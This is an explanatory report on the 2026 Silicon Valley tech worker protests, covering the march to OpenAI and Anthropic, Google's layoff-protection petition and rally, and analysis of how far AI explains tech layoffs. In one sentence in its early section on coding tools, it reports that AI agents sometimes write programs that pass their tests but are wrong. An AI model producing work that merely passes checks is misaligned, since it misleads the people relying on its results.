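# The 2026 Silicon Valley tech worker protests over AI, jobs and human safety

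## What happened in July 2026 and who was protesting

In 2026, tech workers in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area protested against how their industry was developing and using artificial intelligence. They signed petitions and open letters, rallied outside offices, tried to form unions and joined a street march. In July, the Los Angeles Times reported that they were protesting against an AI boom they had helped to build. They objected to layoffs, pressure to use AI tools at work, poor prospects for new programmers and the danger that powerful AI could pose to humanity.

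In this report, a tech worker is an employee, contractor or recently laid-off employee of a technology company in any role, from software engineer to recruiter.

Most of the grievances are about work, and each has its own terms. Critics of the layoffs call it AI-washing when an employer blames AI for job cuts that have other causes. An AI mandate is an employer's demand that staff use AI tools, often backed by usage tracking or performance reviews. Researchers studying the job prospects of new programmers measure AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI can do or speed up.

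The fear for humanity is about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People with this fear direct their protests at AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train frontier models, meaning general AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

### What AI coding tools can do

All of these complaints depend on how good the tools are. The coding assistants of the early 2020s worked rather like predictive text on a phone, suggesting the next few lines as a programmer typed. Later, programmers could describe a small piece of a program to a chatbot in ordinary English, get back working code, then paste it in and test it.

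An AI agent goes further and carries out a task of many steps with little human help. Given a bug report, a coding agent searches the project's files for the likely cause, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. A person then reviews the change. Since the agent needs no attention while it works, one programmer can run several at once.

By mid-2026, AI agents could finish many well-defined programming tasks that would take a person several hours. As of December 2026, they often finish tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. Agents still fail, particularly when the request is vague, and sometimes they write a program that passes its tests but is wrong, so people still have to decide what to build and notice when the result is bad. The job grievances are essentially about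 how many people that work requires, compared with how many used to write the code by hand.

Tech firms now expect most of their employees, in sales as well as software engineering, to use AI regularly, according to *AI Is Changing Tech Work*, a podcast episode from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED.

Better tools do not necessarily mean fewer jobs. Slashdot's *As AI Transforms Silicon Valley, Some Tech Workers Face Evaporating Financial Security*, a digest of a July Washington Post article, includes some of the evidence. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a non-profit that studies labour markets, told the Post that hours worked in the US information sector have dipped since 2022. Over the same period, the sector's output has grown by about 8 per cent a year, more than three times as fast as the economy as a whole. Levanon reads this as a lasting shift towards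 doing more with the same number of people or fewer. He may be right, but the dip began before coding agents could do much, so AI can hardly be the whole explanation. Experts in the same article thought many of the layoffs were probably the result of earlier over-hiring.

The Post also described a talk, shared in the tech industry's group chats, in which a partner at the start-up incubator Y Combinator heralded companies that would need people only for unfamiliar situations, ethical questions and high-stakes moments. An engineer who hears an investor say this has reason to worry about their next job, whatever today's AI tools can do.

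Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more optimistic, telling the press at a conference in New Delhi that automation had eliminated jobs many times before and that people had always found new things to do. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies technology and democracy, told KQED that nothing guarantees a new livelihood for the particular people whose jobs disappear. Both claims can be true, because an economy can create many new jobs without hiring the people who lost the old ones.

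### The events of July

The main events came within ten days of each other:

- **11 July (Saturday).** Marchers walked through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters, calling on the heads of the labs to commit to a conditional pause. This is a promise by one lab to stop developing frontier models if all other major labs credibly do the same.
- **15 July (Wednesday).** A report on executives' security appeared, in a year when people had made threats against the leaders of AI companies.
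- **16 July (Thursday).** Google employees rallied at the company's campus in Mountain View and delivered a petition for protection against layoffs.
- **20 July (Monday).** Staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the San Francisco non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, demanded that it recognise their union. They wanted better job protection and more of a say in how the foundation uses AI, as KQED's *Staff of San Francisco-Based Wikipedia Demand Union Recognition, Raise Concerns Over AI* (2026) reported.

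The march and the Google rally took place five days apart and had little in common. The campaign group Stop The AI Race organised the march and addressed a single demand to the labs' chief executives. The Alphabet Workers Union organised the rally to seek things Google could grant alone, such as guaranteed severance pay. It is a minority union, which means it organises and campaigns but has not won the legal right to bargain for the whole workforce.

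Meeting either demand would do little for the other cause. Google could guarantee everyone's severance and keep building frontier models at full speed. If companies paused building new models, they could still cut staff and use the models they already have.

### Who the protesters were

Press coverage can easily group together people with different stakes. Some fear losing their jobs, some have already lost them, some build AI models, and some have never worked in technology.

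Current employees took part in the largest numbers. Besides the petition at Google, one at Meta over staff monitoring had 1,600 signatures when Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* appeared on 17 June. These workers have bargaining power because their employers need their work, but they also have a salary to lose. In *Google workers are demanding job security protections* (2026), by the local radio station KALW, one of the Google workers, Lubick, recalled deciding that hoping for improvement, or trusting executives to look after their staff, would not be enough.

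Other tech workers had reached that conclusion some years before. In a history of tech organising for Tech Policy Press, Mazo described an earlier wave of workplace protest over social issues, in which most participants met retaliation or silence. From 2019 to 2022 the emphasis moved to working conditions. Employees shared salary figures, wrote open letters demanding the reinstatement of dismissed colleagues and organised unions. The Google petition belongs with these later campaigns, while the march has more in common with the earlier protests because of its concern for everyone outside the industry.

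Laid-off workers are easier to find in newspaper interviews than at rallies. Their main collective action before July was a letter with 600 signatures at Oracle, the business software company. Joseph Tinner, a former product instructor, is a fair example of the workers interviewed. *Hundreds of applications, no jobs and AI replacements*, a March article by Queenie Wong in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he moved easily from Verizon to Fitbit to Workday, then spent almost a year looking for work. Workday, which makes software for personnel departments, cut about 1,750 jobs in 2025, or 8.5 per cent of its staff, and said it was giving priority to investment in AI, according to Wong. A company can cut staff to free money for AI without having any AI that does their work, so laid-off workers may be right to blame the AI boom even if AI did not replace them.

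The Post article described a bleaker case, that of a designer who lost a job at Meta in 2020, eventually gave up looking for design work and now lifts boxes in a warehouse. The layoff came well before current AI tools existed, though they may well have made it harder to return to the profession.

Job insecurity is new to many of these people. Ruth Milkman, a labour sociologist at the City University of New York, told the Post that tech workers were starting to experience the unsteady-feeling jobs or lack of autonomy that workers elsewhere have long complained about. Oliver Raskin, a market researcher who has surveyed attitudes among tech workers, said people used to being among the most upwardly mobile in society suddenly saw themselves on the street. He still hopes the industry's next wave will absorb them, as earlier waves did.

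AI lab staff make up a smaller group. Tech Policy Press treated Google DeepMind employees separately from those at Meta and Oracle, which makes sense because people who train frontier models can object to what the models are for, or to building them at all. Some lab employees have publicly called for a slowdown. They also know things about unreleased systems that outside campaigners cannot know. The groups overlap, since Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and a DeepMind researcher could reasonably worry about both redundancy and human extinction.

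Campaigners from outside the technology companies also took part. Stop The AI Race invited the public to its march and asked people to bring a sign and a friend. The writer Robin Sloan joined the march and explained why in a blog post, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Sloan does not want to outlaw language models, and a march against AI in general would not have appealed to him, but the conditional pause seemed to him a clear demand that the labs could meet.

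An earlier protest shows the mix of protesters more clearly. In March about fifty people from a movement called QuitGPT demonstrated outside OpenAI's headquarters. Futurism reported that one objected to the water and electricity that AI uses, and that another, who refuses to use any AI, objected to its effect on art and journalism. A 26-year-old tech worker there said they were new to protesting. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* includes an interview with a protester dressed as a robot who had worked in tech and knew people at the big AI companies. The protester's complaint was about AI-powered weapons and a new OpenAI contract, not jobs. So tech workers did join protests that outsiders took part in or led, and not always for the reasons that the Los Angeles Times listed in July.

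### How many were tech workers

The evidence is best for Google, because the people who signed and rallied were its own staff. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) put the crowd in Mountain View at more than 100 employees, or roughly one for every forty who signed. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported dozens, which is vaguer but doesn't really contradict ABC7's figure. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 people took the petition around the executives' offices.

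The 4,500 signatures don't measure feeling in July, because the union first circulated the petition in early 2025, according to Quartz, and some people may have signed more than a year before the rally. Some signers may also be from outside Silicon Valley, since union leaders came from across the country to deliver the signatures.

Adding the petition at Meta and the letter at Oracle brings the total to about 6,700 signatures. This is a reasonable minimum for the number of tech workers who had signed a collective complaint by mid-July. It is a poor measure of opposition to AI, because the core demands at Google concern severance pay, voluntary departures and performance ratings, which an employee could support without opposing AI.

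There is no comparable figure for the march on the labs. Sloan estimated the crowd in the low hundreds and gave no breakdown by occupation. San Francisco has so many tech workers that some were very probably among the marchers, but whether they were a tenth of the crowd or most of it is a guess. The other of July's two biggest gatherings, outside Google, drew somewhat more than a hundred tech workers.

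Those crowds are small for an industry that has laid off more than 800,000 people since 2022, according to Layoffs.fyi, a site that tracks announced job cuts. But attendance probably understates the discontent, since employees who fear the next round of cuts have good reason to avoid being photographed at a rally.

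## The Google petition and the Mountain View rally

The campaign that brought Google employees to Mountain View began with the layoffs of January 2023, when the company cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 6 per cent of its workforce. Within two months, almost 1,400 employees had signed an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, as Fortune (2023) reported. They wanted Google to freeze hiring, seek voluntary departures before laying anyone off, give laid-off colleagues priority for vacancies and let people finish scheduled parental or bereavement leave. Smaller rounds of layoffs followed, and in August 2024 the Alphabet Workers Union held forums to work out new demands.

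### How the petition reached 4,500 signatures

The union launched its petition on Google's internal network on 7 January 2025 with just over 400 signatures, according to the timeline in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security*. January was a good time for it because Google reviews its employees' performance that month, and the company had made large layoffs in each of the two previous years, as Ascott (2025) pointed out in *1,300+ Google Workers Petition For Fair Layoffs At Perilous Juncture*. By the end of the month, about 1,400 people had signed.

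That same week, Google offered severance pay to US staff in its Platforms and Devices division who chose to leave. Shibu suggested in *Google Is Offering a 'Voluntary Exit' For Some Employees* that the company was taking up the petitioners' idea. Google had probably started work on the offer earlier, since a few days is very little time to plan a buyout for a whole division. But the union does have some evidence of its influence, as it quotes Pichai as saying that Google brought in the exit packages after listening to employees, and that "It gives people agency".

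Union members first tried to deliver the petition to Pichai in April 2025, when it had more than 2,000 signatures, but got no substantive response, Quartz reported. By 8 October the count had risen only to 2,319, perhaps because Google was offering buyouts in one division after another. It then nearly doubled, passing 3,800 in April 2026 and 4,500 in July.

Repeated layoffs at Google in those nine months gave staff reasons to sign the petition. In October 2025 the company forced out user-experience staff in its Cloud division, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement on UX Layoffs* (2025). In January 2026 it laid off hundreds of people in its hardware, assistant and engineering teams. In the run-up to the rally it laid off more Cloud staff, including some at the security firm Mandiant, and cited a shift of resources towards AI, as Kanchwala reported in *Google Is Quietly Laying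 Off Employees From Its Cloud Division*. Cuts at Meta, about 8,000 jobs by the union's count, also helped to galvanise people at Google, according to The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ* (2026).

Union members also wore campaign T-shirts to work on agreed days, replied en masse to company emails, held Valentine's Day events at ten offices, and set up tables at offices across the country during Alphabet's earnings call in April.

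Alphabet had nearly 191,000 employees at the time of the rally, so the signatures amounted to about 2.4 per cent of its workforce. The share of eligible staff who signed was higher, because the union addressed the petition only to employees in the United States and Canada. The union also listed the signatures on Google's internal network, where managers could presumably read them, and that must have put some people off. The union has only about 1,400 members, so even if all of them signed, more than two-thirds of the signatures came from non-members.

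### The delivery and the rally

At 9 a.m. on 16 July, the delegation set out to find Pichai, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, and the senior vice-presidents Rick Osterloh and Nick Fox. Kurian, Osterloh and Fox were not in their offices, so the workers slid copies of the petition under their doors. At Pichai's office, a member of his staff promised to pass it on.

Union leaders told KQED that this conversation was productive. Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and the union's president, was less pleased with the morning as a whole and complained of closed doors and very little response, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). She called the petition the largest piece of employee feedback on job security that Google had ever received.

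KQED reported dozens of people at the midday rally, The Next Web roughly 100, and ABC7 San Francisco and Quartz more than 100. The workers chanted "Google, Google, you can't hide, we can see your greedy side". One speaker described a colleague who brought a four-year-old to "take your child to work day" and learned there that they had lost their job. Another spoke of people who had lost their visa sponsorship when they were laid off and were at risk of losing their right to stay in the country.

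### What the workers demanded

In the petition, which the Alphabet Workers Union has published, the employees accept that difficult decisions are sometimes necessary and ask Google to carry out layoffs more fairly, not to stop them. They base their case on repeated layoffs at a company in a strong financial position. They do not mention AI, and Google has not confirmed that AI was responsible for its job cuts.

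Their best-known demand is that Google ask for volunteers to leave before it lays anyone off, and pay them at least as much as it would pay people it laid off. Someone close to retirement or planning a career change could then leave with money, and a colleague who needed the job could keep it. Google already does this when it chooses to, but the union wants a rule for the whole company.

A rule would matter most in Google Cloud, where several of the recent forced layoffs took place. Google left Cloud and DeepMind out of past buyout rounds, according to *Google voluntary buyout offers reach Canadian employees* (Wilson, 2026). But buyouts do not always prevent layoffs. Google offered them in Platforms and Devices in early 2025 and later made compulsory cuts in the same division. Some buyouts are also not entirely voluntary. The Alphabet Workers Union noted that Google accompanied its June 2025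 offers with an order for many fully remote employees living within 50 miles of an office to start coming in again. For employees who had arranged their lives around remote work, the buyout may have been the less bad option.

A company has reasons to resist such a rule. The employees who volunteer to leave are often those who can most easily find another job, and Google would lose some control over whom it kept.

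The workers also want Google to guarantee every laid-off employee at least the severance it paid in January 2023, when packages started at 16 weeks of salary. For an engineer earning $200,000 a year, 16 weeks comes to about $61,500. US federal law does not require private employers to pay severance, so Google can change the terms with each round of layoffs. With a guarantee, employees would know in advance how long they could pay their rent after losing their jobs.

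The union says severance packages have slowly shrunk since 2023, but gives no amounts. Its figure of 20,000 layoffs in 2023 also conflicts with TechSpot's count of a little over 14,000 at Alphabet in the whole period since the start of that year. A state severance standard could cover workers at every company, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, included severance standards among the policy options in an executive order on AI and jobs in May.

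Performance ratings are the most disputed item. Google rates its staff through Googler Reviews and Development, or GRAD. According to the union, managers can give each rating to only a set percentage of people. If that is right, someone on a strong team can get a low rating for being slightly weaker than their teammates, and low ratings make people easier to dismiss. Nobel Barakat, a Google software engineer, told Business Insider about colleagues who worked "longer and longer days" hoping to avoid a sudden poor rating.

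Google denies forcing ratings into any particular distribution and says it assesses people on their own performance, role and level. The union's wording varies, and the petition itself makes the milder complaint that GRAD "encourages a particular distribution". A system can do that without a formal quota, for example if senior managers question any team whose ratings look too generous. Only team-by-team ratings figures would settle the matter, and neither side has published them. If Google is right, it could grant this demand without changing how it rates people.

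The union added the fourth and newest demand to the petition in October 2025, after about half of the signers had already signed. It would let laid-off workers take their severance as paid leave, staying on the payroll without working, instead of as a lump sum. The union designed this option mainly for people on work visas, but any laid-off worker could choose it, and many Americans might, because they get their health insurance through their employer.

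An engineer on an H-1B, the usual visa for foreign software engineers, can work only for an employer that sponsors them. If they lose a job at Google, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave the United States. Spouses and children usually have visas that depend on the same job, so they face the same deadline. Hiring at a technology company can easily take two months, so a visa holder may have to accept the first offer, while a US citizen can live on savings or take temporary work and wait for a good one.

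A lump sum helps with the rent but doesn't extend the deadline, because the 60 days normally start after the last day of paid employment. If Google paid the sixteen weeks of severance as leave, that day would come sixteen weeks later, and the engineer would have about 170 days to find a sponsor instead of 60. Google would pay little more than it does now, mainly for the extra months of benefits.

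### Whether Google could afford it

Alphabet's latest quarterly results before the rally showed revenue of $109.9 billion, up 22 per cent on the year before, and an operating profit of $39.7 billion, up 30 per cent. The company's market value of $4.3 trillion was the third highest in the world. Koul told the crowd that it had been just over $1 trillion when the layoffs began.

If Google laid off 3,000 engineers in a year, the upper end of a TechCrunch estimate for the first part of 2026, and each earned $200,000, sixteen weeks' pay for all of them would cost about $185 million. That is less than 0.5% of one quarter's operating profit. Longer-serving staff might cost more, but Google already pays some severance, so the added expense would probably be even smaller.

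The profits therefore strongly support the demand for severance. They are weaker evidence for Koul's broader charge that the layoffs simply put profit before people, because a rich company can still have more staff than it needs in some teams. If Google agreed to the demand, it would mainly give up its freedom to set the terms of each round of cuts.

### Google's answer and what followed

A minority union can publicise grievances, gather signatures and organise protests, and US labour law forbids employers from punishing most workers for acting together over pay and conditions. A minority union cannot make a company negotiate or sign a contract, because an employer only has to negotiate with a union that represents a majority of the workers in question.

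So Google was free to ignore the petition. When the union began in 2021, a Google executive said the company would "continue engaging directly with all our employees" (Fortune, 2021), and the law has not required it to change that policy. Google DeepMind staff in Britain were seeking a stronger position, and by May 2026 they had asked the company to recognise two unions (Fortune, 2026).

The petitioners had asked Google to acknowledge their letter and respond within two weeks, by 30 July. Google did not respond to KQED's request for comment on the day of the rally. Five days after the rally, Google had still not formally replied to the petitioners, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026). The company seems not to have publicly answered the four demands since then.

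In June, before the rally, Google began offering voluntary exit packages to some employees in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, one development the union could welcome. Google confirmed the offers to Reuters in November. Employees in Switzerland who accepted received a month's salary for each year of service, up to twelve months. Someone with ten years at the company would therefore receive ten months' pay, far more than the 16 weeks at which the 2023 packages started. Google has not disclosed the terms in Canada, the only one of the five countries whose staff the petition covers.

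The union often points out that Google has offered these packages to more than 70,000 people since the campaign began. That figure counts everyone who was eligible before the June offers, and Google has not published how many accepted. Saving money is an obvious motive. *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries* (Mion, 2026) reported that heavy spending on AI was weighing on Alphabet's share price. Pressure from employees may explain why Google so often chose buyouts to cut costs.

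There is no sign that Google has granted the other three demands, and the layoffs continued. In early August, three weeks after the rally, Google announced 52 job cuts in Washington state, affecting remote staff and offices in Seattle, Kirkland and Redmond, according to KIRO 7's *Google lays off 52 employees across several WA locations* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google layoffs hit 52 jobs in Washington state*, called this the first significant reduction there since 2023. In November Google Cloud confirmed that it had cut about 30 roles in India but called rumours of mass layoffs there "totally inaccurate", according to Free Press Journal's *'Totally Inaccurate'* (2026).

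Both cuts were tiny compared with the company's hiring. Alphabet had 204,757 employees at the end of September, about 14,600 more than a year earlier. Google was replacing some kinds of worker with others while growing overall. In April the union could still boast that no other large technology company had a buyout programme like Google's, but in late October Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees.

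## Tech layoffs and how much of them AI explains

Google's workforce grew by thousands in the same year that its staff protested about layoffs. The big layoff totals that newspapers quoted in 2026 don't reflect this kind of growth, because they count layoffs at tech companies but not hiring. The reasons given for the cuts usually come from the employers.

### How many people lost their jobs

Layoffs.fyi, the best-known tally, counted 122,549 people laid off at 257 tech companies in 2025, down from 152,922 at 551 companies in 2024, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026). By early September 2026, it had counted 123,305 people at 289 companies for the year, Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) reported. That was already more than in all of 2025, but still far below the total of about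 264,000 in 2023, the worst year.

The average cut has also grown, from about 280 people per company in 2024 to about 430 in 2026. Oracle, Amazon and Dell made some of the biggest cuts.

Roger Lee, a start-up founder, has run Layoffs.fyi since 2020 and asks readers of its *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker* to tell him about any layoffs he has missed. A count made this way is likely to include layoffs announced by a large company but miss a start-up that quietly lets eight people go. It also tends to miss contractors whose agency ends their assignment and employees who resign after a poor performance rating. The tracker covers every kind of job at tech companies worldwide, so it includes a laid-off recruiter at Meta but not a laid-off programmer at a bank.

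Other trackers' counts are much higher. TrueUp, a tech jobs site, had a 2026 total of 196,349 people by 23 October, according to *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026). Gonzales warned that this figure includes layoffs that companies had announced but not yet carried out. TrueUp's count covers seven more weeks, but that can't account for the gap of 73,000 between the two sites. The sites probably differ in which companies they class as tech companies and when they count a planned layoff.

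The usual source for US layoff figures is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts announced by US-based employers. Tech companies announced 178,450 cuts from January to November 2026, up 16 per cent on the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The total for all other industries roughly halved, from about 1,017,000 to 514,000. Tech workers who felt that their industry was doing unusually badly were right, at least about layoffs.

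#### The Bay Area

Tech layoffs in the Bay Area passed 10,000 for the year by the end of June, according to *Bay Area tech layoffs top 10,000 this year* (Cao, 2026). Joint Venture Silicon Valley, a local research group, counted 7,295 in the first half of the year. *Tech layoffs in 2026 already nearing 2025 total* (Bensen, 2026) reported that this was only 9 per cent short of the group's total for all of 2025, which implies about 8,000 layoffs that year. The two totals for 2026 presumably differ because the Bay Area is larger than Silicon Valley.

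Local layoff counts can draw on the notices that California requires from larger employers, generally 60 days before a mass layoff. These notices are more reliable than press reports, but they leave out cuts too small to require one. They also show layoffs outside tech. *Tri-Valley employers implement mass layoffs* (Lyman, 2026) lists the oil company Chevron and the health provider Kaiser alongside Workday among the employers making repeated cuts in the Tri-Valley, east of San Francisco Bay.

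The Bay Area has several hundred thousand tech jobs, so 10,000 layoffs in six months came to a few per cent of them at most. Employment will have fallen by less than that, if it fell at all, because the AI labs and other companies were hiring. That hiring doesn't help laid-off workers whose skills the growing companies don't want. In June, a CalMatters story that CapRadio carried under the headline *Why Bay Area tech layoffs aren't raising recession fears — yet* treated the damage as contained.

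### The cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger also records the reason an employer gives for each cut, and has tracked AI as a reason since 2023. In 2025, employers attributed 54,836 of 1,206,374 cuts to AI, or 4.5 per cent, according to Challenger figures quoted in vishalblog's *AI Automation and the Labor Market 2025-2026*. From January to November 2026, they attributed 142,393 of 692,510 cuts to AI, or 20.6 per cent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

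| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced US cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, partly because the total fell. According to Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025), 2025 was only the sixth year since 1993 in which employers had announced at least 1.1 million cuts by the end of November, and about 300,000 of them were in government. Government cuts then fell by 92 per cent in 2026. With government jobs excluded from both years, AI's share still rises from about 6 per cent to 21 per cent.

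The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 7 per cent of announced cuts in January and about 40 per cent in May, when they attributed 38,579 job cuts to it, a monthly record, according to IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). The number was 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI tools improved throughout this period, so the swings can't reflect what the tools could do. A month's total can depend on a few large companies and how they choose to explain their cuts.

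In November, for example, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state. Challenger appears to have counted most of a four-year plan in one month's figures. Some of those jobs may never be cut, and others will disappear as people retire.

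Looser definitions of an AI layoff give larger numbers. A report from the website TradingPlatforms found that companies had cited AI as a factor in 91,215 of 163,427 tech layoffs worldwide by early August, or 56 per cent, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026). Layoffs.fyi counts layoffs that the company or the press attributed to AI, according to Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*. Its list includes cuts to pay for AI investment, cuts where AI replaces people, and cuts by companies whose markets AI has disrupted. Workers replaced by AI may need a new occupation, while those laid off to fund a data centre may find the same job at another company.

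### Salesforce and software that does the work

Salesforce, the San Francisco business software company, is the usual example of AI directly replacing staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that he had cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000, explaining, "I need less heads". A year later, IBTimes UK repeated the quote in the headline of *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026).

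Customer support suits AI agents well because many questions are routine. The agent reads a customer's question, searches the help pages and the customer's records, and writes an answer. If it can't solve the problem, it passes the conversation to a person. A company can easily count the questions an agent settles alone, so Salesforce could tell fairly precisely how much human work its agent had saved.

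Not all of the 4,000 jobs were cut through layoffs. Salesforce said at the time that it had stopped filling support vacancies because fewer cases reached its staff, and that it had moved hundreds of people into other work such as sales. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) lists 5,000 layoffs at the company that year, many of them in customer service, which does not quite match Benioff's figure. Benioff's claim that AI replaced thousands of his employees also helps Salesforce sell the same kind of agent to other companies. The replacement was probably real, but 4,000 is best read as an upper estimate of the support jobs that AI removed, and fewer people than that were put out of work.

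The evidence that AI explains later cuts at Salesforce is weaker. In August 2026 the company laid off 133 people in San Francisco and Washington state, its third round of the year. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* that the company's official filings did not mention AI, but Benioff credited it. Another round followed in November. The company had not disclosed the size of that round when Kanchwala (2026), in *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'*, described a senior manager whose last day was her twelfth anniversary there.

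That week Salesforce's shares fell by more than 10 per cent, amid reports of the layoffs and a cyberattack. Investors were also worried that AI could undermine established software companies, according to *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* (Silverman, 2026). If customers can build their own tools with AI, Salesforce may lose business and need fewer staff, even in departments where AI does none of the work.

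### Meta, Oracle and the cost of the AI boom

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, roughly a tenth of the company. The cuts were meant to offset its investment in AI, and Meta was also considering moving as many as 7,000 other employees into AI-related roles, according to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026). Reassigning that many people would suggest that Meta still had plenty of work for employees but had chosen to spend its money on different work.

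But cutting wages pays for little of Meta's AI spending. If each of the 8,000 workers cost the company $400,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, which is a generous guess, dismissing them all would save $3.2 billion a year. In January, Meta told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, largely for AI. The savings would cover about ten days of that. They matter more to Meta's reported profits, because accounting rules spread the cost of data centres over several years. They also let executives show nervous shareholders that the company is cutting some costs.

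Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also told investors in January that one very talented person could now complete projects that used to need a big team. Meta may therefore have expected AI to make up for some of the missing staff, and employees already angry about the company's monitoring of their work had reason to suspect this. But the evidence better supports Meta's public explanation, which is mainly financial.

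Money explains more of the layoffs at Oracle. The company cut 25,254 roles between January and early August, more than any other tech company in 2026, according to IANS. That is about 16 per cent of the 162,000 people it employed in May 2025. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for AI companies, including OpenAI, and has much less profit than Meta to pay for them. In January, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion a year. That saving could cover between a sixth and a fifth of the roughly $50 billion of capital spending Oracle was planning for its financial year to May. The former employees who signed the letter about severance could fairly say that the money saved on their salaries was helping to pay for AI data centres.

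### Cutting staff before the gains arrive

Managers can also dismiss people because they expect AI to do the work later, and this is probably common. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential — Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of about 1,000 executives around the world. Some 60 per cent said their organisations had already cut staff in anticipation of AI, and 21 per cent had made large cuts. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Executives may not remember their motives accurately, but they have little reason to overstate how often they dismissed people on a forecast, since admitting it is unflattering.

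AI partly explains Workday's layoffs of February 2025. AI agents could not have done most of the laid-off employees' work at the time, and the company said it would keep hiring in AI and other priority areas. Workday charges customers largely by how many employees they have, so it had to plan for a market in which AI created demand for new products but shrank customers' workforces. The layoffs were therefore partly a way to pay for AI and partly preparation for that change in its market.

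In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, co-founder of Block, the payments company that runs Cash App, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He openly attributed the cuts to AI tools and smaller teams, and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's gross profit was growing at the time, but its staff had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2023. Even if Dorsey was sincere, Block might have needed to shrink without AI.

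If a company lays off workers because it expects gains from AI and those gains don't arrive, the remaining staff do the extra work or the company hires again. These layoffs are particularly hard to classify because an employer can honestly give AI as its reason and still be wrong about what the technology can do.

### The argument that companies are AI-washing

At a conference in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, whose company has an interest in people believing that its products can do their jobs, said that some employers were AI-washing, or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He said that AI was also actually displacing some workers, but that he did not know the proportions.

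Chief executives have a motive for AI-washing: attributing layoffs to AI makes them sound like progress, while blaming overhiring admits a mistake and blaming a loss of customers will frighten investors. Tom's Hardware described accusations that firms had exaggerated what AI could do to play down poor business performance. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, suggested in January 2026 that AI layoffs increasingly looked like "corporate fiction", according to a headline on Fortune's *Layoffs* page.

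Legal documents are a useful check because companies are more careful in them than in interviews. Since March 2025, New York state has asked employers, on its form for reporting mass layoffs, whether AI or automation was a cause. For most of the first year, no company ticked the box. This suggests that few employers were willing to state formally that AI or automation had replaced workers, and the contrast between Salesforce's filings and Benioff's remarks is consistent with that. It doesn't prove that AI had no part in the layoffs, since an employer that is cutting jobs to pay for data centres can truthfully say that it hasn't automated them.

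Companies can also make large cuts during a boom for reasons other than AI. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, has benefited greatly from the AI boom. Its sales rose by 16 per cent in 2025, yet in January 2026 it announced 1,700 job cuts. Its finance chief said the cuts would remove unnecessary layers of the organisation (Fortune, 2026). Companies that blame their layoffs on AI may also have too many managers.

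#### Hiring in the pandemic

Economists told Cao that the Bay Area's layoffs reflected both heavier investment in AI and a retreat from pandemic-era hiring. Meta, for example, grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 86,000 at the end of 2022, as people stuck at home spent more time and money online.

Pandemic overhiring explains the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 very well, but it explains those of 2026 less well. Meta shrank to about 67,000 people by the end of 2023, then grew to nearly 79,000 by the end of 2025. It had already corrected most of its overhiring before the 2026 layoffs, so many of the people it dismissed that year must have been in jobs it had filled, or chosen to keep, after the correction.

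#### Interest rates

Tech companies often lose money for years in the hope of large profits later, and high interest rates make those later profits worth less today. A promise of $1 million in ten years is worth about $905,000 today at an interest rate of 1 per cent, but about $614,000 at 5 per cent. When the US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from nearly zero in early 2022 to more than 5 per cent in mid-2023, investors stopped rewarding growth regardless of losses, and start-ups found it harder to raise money.

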